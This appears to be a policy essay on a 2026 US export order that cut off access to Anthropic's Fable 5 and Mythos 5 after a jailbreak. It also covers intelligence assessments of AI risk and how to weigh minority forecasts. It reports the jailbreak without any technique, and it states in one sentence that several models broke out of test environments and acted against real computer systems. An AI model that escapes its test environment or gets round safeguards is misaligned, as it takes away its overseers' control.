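On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed under it. Mythos 5 was the less restricted model, but it came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Fable 5 was for the general public, and officials doubted the safeguards meant to make this safe. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, writing to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export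 Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

The shutdown also affected people who test models for governments. Straight Arrow reported that the British institute could no longer use Mythos. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) repeated a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access too.

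### One jailbreak, two assessments

Officials gave technical reasons for the order and also blamed Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made it possible to operate a "cyber weapon", and a White House official said the administration felt it had "proof" after the NSA looked at Amazon's findings. A person familiar with the government's thinking told POLITICO that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously instead of dismissing it as isolated. A senior official made the same complaint in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

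Anthropic replied on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the jailbreak narrow and said it had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known. It also said that in thousands of hours of testing, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Anthropic later published more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or a government laboratory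 with access to the report could repeat the comparison. CyberScoop reported that some outside specialists, including Katie Moussouris, had come to a similar view and thought nobody had shown that a jailbreak gave access to the dangerous new abilities that worried officials.

The NSA's reported answer and Anthropic's tests are compatible because they addressed different questions. The NSA considered whether someone could get past the safeguards, and Anthropic considered whether the people who did so had gained anything they could not get elsewhere. Officials treated the ability to get past the safeguards as enough for an order, while the company treated the lack of any such gain as enough to keep selling.

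The third and most important question was how likely someone was to find a wide jailbreak soon, given that outsiders had found a narrow one within days. Neither side had direct evidence on this. Anthropic itself had written that universal jailbreaks would probably turn up eventually, but argued that they would be expensive to find and that it would notice attackers using them. An official might think the chance of a disaster in the next month was only 2 per cent and still want the model withdrawn while the company fixed the problem, while a security specialist could accept the same figure and object that defenders were losing their best tool in the meantime. Neither the government nor Anthropic published a probability, so outsiders can't tell whether they disagreed about how great the danger was or about how much danger to accept.

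Opponents of the order also disagreed with each other about the model. The signatories of the open letter thought Mythos was not uniquely good, while Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. If Anthropic is right, more depends on its safeguards, and the government had more reason to worry about them than the letter suggests.

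Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A scale like this would have shown on 12 June where the two sides differed, much as Kent's table of probability words was meant to do for estimates. But the companies that would face restrictions are writing the scale, so a government would have reason to set its own thresholds.

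### A licence requirement without reasons

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The government had sent such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

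Both grounds were doubtful in this case. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreigner, including a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that Commerce never explained which military-intelligence uses it had in mind.

It is also unclear whether giving someone access to a model is an export. A customer of Fable 5 types a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. The best counter-argument is that access can transfer some of the technology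 through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing as law, because the bureau has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticised the government for not publishing the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, revealing the legal basis but not the evidence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called it a "standardless export letter". He considered the legal authority plausible, but argued that Congress should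 create a proper framework if the government is going to switch models on and off. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, members of the House said the order raised important questions for other AI developers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* doubted that export controls could work on software at all, since inspectors can't track it by serial number as they do physical goods.

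Acting first and explaining later can be justified, because a formal rule takes months and a model may spread a dangerous ability within days. Keeping the details from the public is also justified, since describing an unrepaired jailbreak would tell attackers how to use it. But this doesn't explain why the letter Anthropic received lacked specific details of the concern. The company said that on 12 June the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic eventually repaired the fault using Amazon's report. It could have started sooner if it had received a written account of the problem by the time the order arrived.

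### Whether the agencies agreed

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call from Amazon and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order, because the law does not require them to review this kind of letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export licence applications.

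No disagreement over the order between the NSA, the Commerce Department, CAISI and the White House has become public. Press accounts describe Commerce, the Treasury and the White House as sharing one view, but this is weak evidence that everyone agreed. The Energy Department's doubts about the aluminium tubes got into print in 2002 because the agencies had to meet to coordinate a text. No such meeting was necessary in June 2026, so an NSA analyst who thought the jailbreak was real but minor would have had no joint text in which to record that view in a footnote.

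The closest thing to evidence of internal dissent comes from Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate on 12 June. They may have reached this view only after the order, or thought that even extraordinarily strong safeguards were not enough for a model like this. Anthropic quotes no document, and CAISI's own assessment is not public.

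The sequence is harder to understand because both the administration and the British institute had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told POLITICO that the government had raised no objection in several conversations. Either the reviewers had not looked for this kind of jailbreak, or they had considered it and thought it acceptable, or more senior officials later took a stricter view of the same risk, which is the only case in which officials overruled their own specialists.

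The outside specialists recorded their dissent in the open letter, but it is hard to tell whether they influenced anyone. The government lifted the order two weeks after they wrote. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. WIRED had reported in mid-June that Commerce would probably allow Fable 5 back only once Anthropic had fully dealt with the jailbreak. That is enough to explain the outcome, even if officials never changed their minds about how dangerous the model had been. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warned that the terms of the settlement still needed careful scrutiny. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

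## US threat assessments of AI in 2026 and the officials who disagree

The government kept its reasons for the June export order secret, but American intelligence agencies publish a general judgment on AI every year in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The report covers threats from drug smuggling to nuclear weapons. The 2026 edition came out on 18 March, about three weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and used information available up to 14 March. In its introduction, the agencies promise "nuanced, independent, and unvarnished" intelligence.

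### Two sentences on human control

About one of the 34 pages in the US threat assessment covers AI. ODNI (2026) calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and writes mostly about competition. It judges that China is the most capable competitor and aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. ODNI writes that staying ahead gives the United States "first-mover advantage".

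ODNI addresses human control in two sentences. In one, it says it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". In the other, which follows a list of military and intelligence uses, it says these uses need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. ODNI doesn't explain how people might lose control or how likely that is, so an analyst who thinks loss of control is imminent and one who thinks the idea is absurd could both agree with these sentences.

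The AI page uses none of the probability words from Directive 203. Elsewhere in the assessment, ODNI writes that Beijing "probably" will keep working for unification with Taiwan short of conflict, and that foreign hackers "almost certainly" will continue their attacks. On AI, it writes "will" or "has the potential to". The page also gives no confidence level and records no dissent. The agencies may have included both in a classified version, since ODNI offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

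ODNI's assessment projects that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and it discusses a code-breaking quantum computer that no country has built. Even if the assessment deals mainly with threats in the coming year, it could also have included a forecast about AI with a number and a date.

The assessment's pages on hacking don't mention AI, although a month earlier the British institute AISI had shortened its estimate of how long models' hacking abilities take to double. The AI page says only that the technology could influence cyber operations. The pages on biological weapons mention gene editing and synthetic biology but not AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that the assessment also left out AI-generated disinformation.

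### Warnings from cyber agencies, the CIA and Congress

On 22 June the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expect frontier models to "exceed current industry expectations" and transform both attack and defence, and they put the timeline at months rather than years.

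One of the two American signatories was from the NSA, which is among the agencies whose collective view ODNI published in March. The March text did not mention AI in its pages on hacking, but three months later the NSA signed one that said companies had months to prepare. Mythos is the obvious explanation for the change, but the signatories name no model and cite no evidence. They also don't say what the industry's expectations are, so nobody can check whether the models exceeded them.

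The six signatories advise companies to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who has access and practice responding to a break-in. They concede that none of this is new. Companies would benefit from these steps even if AI stopped improving, so an official who doubted the timeline could still have signed. Although the signatures are good evidence of agreement on the advice, they are therefore weak evidence of agreement on the forecast.

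CIA director John Ratcliffe went further on 30 June, when he told an Amazon cloud conference in Washington that it would be "not misplaced" to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described the remark as a tacit defence of the administration's hard line on releasing such models. The Commerce Department withdrew the export order the same day.

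The comparison to nuclear weapons conveys that officials think the models are too dangerous to leave to the market, but it is misleading about how a government could control them. A state needs scarce nuclear material to build a bomb, while anyone can download open-weight models that are only months behind the leading ones. Companies also use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses, and nuclear weapons have no such use. Speeches don't go through coordination as estimates do, so a CIA analyst who thought the comparison was exaggerated had no draft to object to.

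The House Intelligence Committee published its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* on 31 August 2026, shortly before the 25th anniversary of the 11 September attacks. The review examines what came of the commission's recommendations. According to IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats*, it adds 20 of its own, including one to prepare for unexpected "Black Swan" risks as AI spreads. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said the country could not repeat the "failure of imagination" that the commission had found.

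According to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026), Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University testified to the committee that AI presents "a similar kind of challenge" to the one the government faced in 2001. He said the government had failed then to take seriously a threat that did not fit its existing categories, and had not connected information scattered among its agencies.

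The passages that reached the press are about misuse. According to 凤凰网's *911事件25年后，美国又嗅到了新威胁* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of CNBC's reporting, the committee warned that frontier models could make it easier for terrorists to plan and carry out more destructive attacks, and that developers' safeguards might not keep up. It also urged the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. But the agencies have recognized the threat of terrorists with highly destructive weapons since at least 2001. By Buchanan's standard, an AI system that acts without orders is the harder test of imagination. By late August, such a system was easy to imagine because several models had recently broken out of their test environments and acted against real computer systems.

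Leaders of both parties signed the committee's report, and members approved it by voice vote. A voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, so it can't show whether anyone opposed the report because they thought its AI passages overstated or understated the danger.

### What 111 practitioners told a survey

None of these warnings mentions an official who disagrees, but a survey gives some idea of what officials think when they aren't named. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked 111 people more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that 87 per cent of respondents were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. Of these employees, nearly half had worked in the Defense Department, a third in the President's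 executive office, and about a fifth, or some 20 people, in the intelligence agencies.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match humans in all fields? | median 2032 |
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | median 33%; 87% of respondents gave at least 10% |
| Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least 10%; most gave less |
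| Probability of human extinction caused by AI within 50 years | a majority gave less than 1% |
| Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe, in return for the benefits of AI leadership | 35% of respondents chose less than 1%; 26% chose 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to choose |

The median answer was 33 per cent, but few respondents gave an answer near it. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent and clustered at both ends of that range. Respondents were also evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI that matches humans in everything, with 39 per cent on each side.

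How to interpret the answers depends on what respondents understood by "outside human control". The phrase could cover an AI agent that escapes from a test for an afternoon, or a system that nobody can ever shut down again. If it covers the brief escape, the event happened within weeks of the survey's end, and the right answer was close to 100 per cent. The answers about catastrophe suggest that many respondents had something fairly mild in mind. Someone who gives 33 per cent for loss of control and 3 per cent for a catastrophe must think that at most one loss of control in eleven would kill ten million people. The 87 per cent figure does not come from the question about catastrophe, so an official would be wrong to quote it as the share of practitioners who fear disaster.

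The respondents' views on threats in general were closer to the official documents. Asked for the three greatest threats from AI, 72 per cent included misuse by adversaries, which also worried the House committee. But 51 per cent included automated disinformation, which ODNI had omitted, and 39 per cent included people gradually handing decisions over to AI, a danger that involves no escape or attack. One respondent described this last danger as not knowing what people had outsourced to AI or which human skills had weakened in the meantime.

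### What the sample can support

The institute recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations and offered $150 for a completed survey. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the project as a partner. It also published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The think tank says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in surveys of this kind. Still, people who dismiss the risk of losing control of AI had less reason than others to spend 40 minutes on the survey.

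Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue, and 85 per cent of the respondents work on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs. The foreword makes the less careful claim that the sample size was meant to ensure that the audience "was not overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not correct the bias that comes from inviting people from the same networks.

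The sample can still set a lower limit on the share of invited people who are worried about loss of control. If all 111 participants answered that question, about 97 of them put the probability at 10 per cent or more. Even if all 239 people who were invited but didn't take part would have given a lower figure, those 97 would make up 28 per cent of the 350 invited. A minister can therefore no longer assume that only a few eccentrics hold this view, although the result doesn't show what share of all national security officials do.

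The survey's most striking claim has a weaker basis. According to the foreword, "a majority of respondents" consider the risk of catastrophe to be at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers about both the risk and the acceptable level, and 34 of them fit that description. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both, such as 1 to 5 per cent, so they may think the risk is 2 per cent and the limit should be 4. About 25 of the 111 clearly put the risk above their limit.

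The respondents' expertise is in how the government works. They largely agreed that it can't test AI systems without help, depends on the companies that sell them, and has no procedure for acting on a sign that people are losing control of AI. A minister should take this more seriously than the 33 per cent, because a former diplomat's guess about the year AI will match humans is worth no more than any other well-read person's.

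The respondents can hardly be called dissenters from the March assessment, because ODNI gave no probability of losing control. An official who puts it at 33 or 75 per cent contradicts nothing in the text. If ODNI had reported that its analysts' estimates ran from, say, 5 to 60 per cent, and had explained why, readers would have learned more than they did from the two sentences about keeping control. Instead, the range appeared in a think tank's survey. Its answers are confidential, so officials who read it cannot ask the respondent who answered 75 per cent what she knows.

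### Fewer joint texts and more cautious analysts

Officials can put such a disagreement on the record only if there is a joint text to disagree with. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters report based on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, says that such texts have become rarer. The CIA stopped writing assessments jointly with the National Intelligence Council in 2025, during a feud with Tulsi Gabbard's ODNI. It still shared intelligence with the council and worked with it on some reports, but its analysts concentrated on their own papers. The council had relied heavily on those analysts and had also lost staff, and its production slowed.

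Officials dispute part of this. A CIA spokeswoman said the agency "participates fully" in assessments made through the council, and an ODNI official said the number of assessments had stayed close to "historic trendlines". Another US official conceded that Gabbard had not used the council but said that Jay Clayton, who became Director of National Intelligence in August 2026, recognises its value. Clayton has resumed briefing Congress on threats to elections, which Gabbard's office had stopped. But two US officials said that problems from the feud persist.

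Separate papers can have an advantage over joint ones because agencies that write independently don't need each other's consent. Kent's joint estimates sometimes blurred a disagreement to get everyone to agree. But a reader of separate papers has to receive both and notice where they differ. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, said that weakening coordination results in "little lily pads" and that "everybody can pick their own lily pad to listen to". A President who wants to hear that AI poses no special danger could read only the agency that thinks so. A footnote in a joint estimate is harder to avoid because it is on the same page as the judgment.

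In a more serious allegation, two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst who says the administration fired her from the National Security Council staff for being transgender, said that the President "treats unwelcome information as disloyalty". The White House did not respond to Reuters. The officials did not say which subjects analysts were avoiding, and nothing in Reuters's report shows that AI is one of them. Three anonymous sources also can't establish how common this caution is. The WMD Commission looked for political pressure on analysts in the Iraq case and found none, but nobody has carried out a comparable inquiry into this allegation.

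If the allegation is true, readers can infer less from the absence of dissent in a text such as ODNI's page on AI. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that at least one agency disagrees with the page. If a disagreeing agency would say so in print 80 per cent of the time, seeing no dissent should lower that chance to about 17 per cent. If it would say so only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 44 per cent, and the reader has learned little. The public edition of a threat assessment was never the most likely place for a dissent, so the absence of one there was weak evidence even before analysts had any reason to be afraid.

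### The case for speed

The White House has taken a position on AI that an analyst could contradict. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that President Trump's executive orders have prioritized removing obstacles to the use of AI. In June 2026 he directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to bring in frontier models faster. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its users intend.

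The argument for going faster rests on competition with China. ODNI believes that the leader in AI gains economic and military advantages, and that China wants the lead by 2030. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a Stanford index that put American models only about 3 points ahead in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. If the United States slowed down alone, China might well overtake it, and the most powerful systems would then belong to a government that Washington trusts even less than it trusts American companies. Someone who accepts this argument can think that loss of control is a real danger and still want to go faster.

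The Pentagon's sentence compares two risks without giving the size of either, so it is hard to say what evidence would reverse its conclusion. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that a system which doesn't reliably follow orders is still an advantage to whoever has it first. This may be true of a model that makes occasional mistakes when sorting satellite images, but it is less plausible for one that runs cyber operations and sometimes attacks targets nobody chose.

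The government's own warnings also complicate the administration's argument for speed. The NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) lists an advisory of 8 September in which the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of copying American models through "industrial-scale" distillation. If the companies can do this cheaply, each American advance also helps China, and building faster gives the United States a shorter lead than the administration hopes. Officials could answer that the United States should protect its models better rather than build them more slowly.

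Fear of China and fear of AI overlapped among practitioners. In the survey, 54 per cent expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and those who worried about military use of AI ranked the loss of American technological superiority among their main concerns. When weighing speed against safety, respondents leaned only slightly towards caution. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk", while others wanted money moved from the race to arms control.

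### The developers' staff

The strongest public call for a slower pace was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI developers signed in the summer of 2026. They warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They were particularly concerned about automated development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

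The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", rather than to stop its own companies unilaterally. This partly answers the argument about China, because countries that can check on each other could slow down together. But the tools don't exist yet, and China would have to agree to use them. An official who thinks Beijing would cheat can accept everything the signatories say about the danger and still reject their proposal.

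Like the Energy Department's centrifuge engineers, the signatories know the technology first-hand, and some have probably worked with models that no government has tested. Most would probably also lose money if their employers slowed down, which makes the letter more credible than a forecast that helps sell a product. But the thousand signatures are not independent judgments, and the letter had to be general enough for everyone to sign. It does not quantify the "real risk" it describes, and confidentiality rules keep out the evidence that would be most useful to an assessor.

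None of the official documents of 2026 provides a way for these people to contribute what they know. If ODNI wanted to use the letter, it could invite a dozen signatories with security clearances to give separate, confidential estimates, with reasons, before analysts draft the next assessment.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", whereas researchers use the term for systems far more capable than any human. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, the force is meant to coordinate federal policy "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", protect the interests of all Americans and improve their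 lives. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The other members named so far are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them heads an organisation that tests frontier models, such as the Commerce Department's CAISI or the NSA, although more members may follow. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies. He did not mention academic researchers or government testers, and the reported announcement has no provision for specialists who disagree with the group's conclusions.

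Clayton now has two conflicting responsibilities. As Director of National Intelligence, he must tell the President how dangerous AI is, and as head of the force, he must keep America ahead in it. American procedure is meant to keep these roles separate. If an analyst at the National Intelligence Council concluded that the newest American models were more likely to escape control than to give the country a lasting lead, her draft would go to Clayton, who is also responsible for securing that lead.

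The arrangement could also work in her favour, because Clayton can put an intelligence assessment in front of the other members of the force himself. Whether he does will depend partly on him and partly on whether analysts think it is safe to write such a draft. He could easily make it safer by requiring every AI assessment the force uses to include a probability from each agency and a designated place for dissent. The intelligence agencies already require analysts who write for the force to tell readers about significant differences in judgment, but that rule doesn't bind the force itself.

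## How much weight a minority forecast should get

If every agency on Clayton's task force supplied its own probability, someone would still have to decide how to use the probabilities. One option is an opinion pool, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one, but pools differ greatly in how much weight they give a minority. With any pool, whoever chooses the people to include also has a large say in which view is the minority.

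### Who counts as the minority

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel on AI, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as a system that beats even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The panel's superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political events, also gave 80 per cent but said 2047.

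In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, people who had published at leading AI conferences estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Asking instead when all occupations could be fully automated moved the date 69 years later, to 2116, although a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job.

People in or near the laboratories expect all this much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found that the leaders of frontier AI companies expected significantly more progress than the median expert. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, goes further. In *Q3.5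 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep its AIs and fire all its human researchers than employ the best humans in the world without AI.

The same group also runs a survey that anyone can fill in. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents in the 2025 round gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task.

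| Who answered | What they were dating | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's researchers | 2027 |
| Volunteers in its 2025 survey | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| National security practitioners, 2026 | AI that matches humans in all fields | 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
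| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | machines better than humans at every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | all occupations fully automatable | 2116 |

An expert who forecasts 2032 is early compared with LEAP, typical among the practitioners and late compared with the AI Futures Project. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, since a machine could replace AI researchers long before it could replace dentists, and some comes from who took part. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that the public forecasting site Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* adds that a group's forecast can change without anyone changing their mind, because different people answered the second time.

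Readers can also misread what a forecast date measures. LEAP's 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 per cent than 50. The question is also about what most panelists will agree on, which may differ from what has happened. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute previously revised a published result after critics showed that a similarly worded question had asked people to predict the panel's judgment rather than the event itself.

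Experts whose policy views look like dissent to officials in Washington may be in the majority in their profession. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A government deciding how much weight to give a minority should first record whom it asked and why it chose them.

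### How earlier forecasts scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers.

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. The tournament also covered three standard tests of language models. Across all four results, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

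These results don't establish that experts deserve more weight on AI. The experts also expected more than the superforecasters did from green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and actual progress on both fell short of both groups' forecasts. Someone who always expects technology to move quickly will forecast AI well but hydrogen badly. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue.

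The four AI results are also weaker evidence than they look, because all four depended on how fast large language models improved. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but if they amount to only one surprise, the ratio is about 3 to 1.

Forecasters have sometimes erred the other way. In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023 (Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). Prieto found that forecasts that were too optimistic about progress usually missed badly. In those cases, the true value fell more often in the range to which forecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance than in the range just below their middle estimate.

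More recent forecasts, when wrong, have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts expected the best AI model at the end of the year to manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median forecast for when a model would manage eight-hour tasks was 2030. If task length doubled only every seven months from METR's measurement, a model would reach eight hours in early 2027.

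In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, experts had done better, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September. But he scored the forecasts over a period of unusually fast progress, which favours whoever expected the most. Over a slow 18 months, the same company leaders would have looked far too optimistic.

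The AI Futures Project is an example of how quickly a verdict on a minority forecast can change. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development in 2027. By the end of 2025 progress looked slower, and Kokotajlo moved his own date to around 2030, as reported in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. A sceptic could have concluded then that the group had been proved wrong.

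In November 2026 METR reported, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lifland and colleagues then brought their forecast dates forward again, and they estimate from METR's figures that AI itself now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They were already outliers, yet three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by then a probability of less than 4 per cent. Some people now say they have been vindicated, but that is premature because nobody has yet built the system they predict.

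### Ten forecasts and one number

Suppose a ministry asks a panel of ten for the probability that releasing a new model will lead to a major attack on the power grid within a year. Eight general analysts say 2 per cent, while two engineers who have spent their careers protecting power grids say 30 per cent.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Here it is 2 per cent, and it would still be 2 per cent if the engineers had said 99. This helps when extreme answers come from typing errors or from people who misread the question. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median of the AI Futures Project's volunteers was also about right on the 2025 benchmarks. But the median is the wrong way to find out what a specialist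 minority knows, because any group smaller than half can move it only slightly.

The linear pool is the ordinary average:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The weights *w* add up to 1. With equal weights, the panel's figure is (8 × 2 + 2 × 30) ÷ 10, or 7.6 per cent. This is the right answer if the minister believes that exactly one of the ten experts has understood the problem and that each is equally likely to be the one.

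The log-odds pool averages the logarithms of the odds:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ log(*p*₁ ÷ (1 − *p*₁)) + … + *w*ₙ log(*p*ₙ ÷ (1 − *p*ₙ))

Two per cent is odds of 1 to 49, and 30 per cent is 3 to 7. Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives about 1 to 27, or 3.6 per cent. This method suits a panel whose members all have an imprecise view of the same thing and are as likely to overestimate the odds by a given factor as to underestimate them by that factor.

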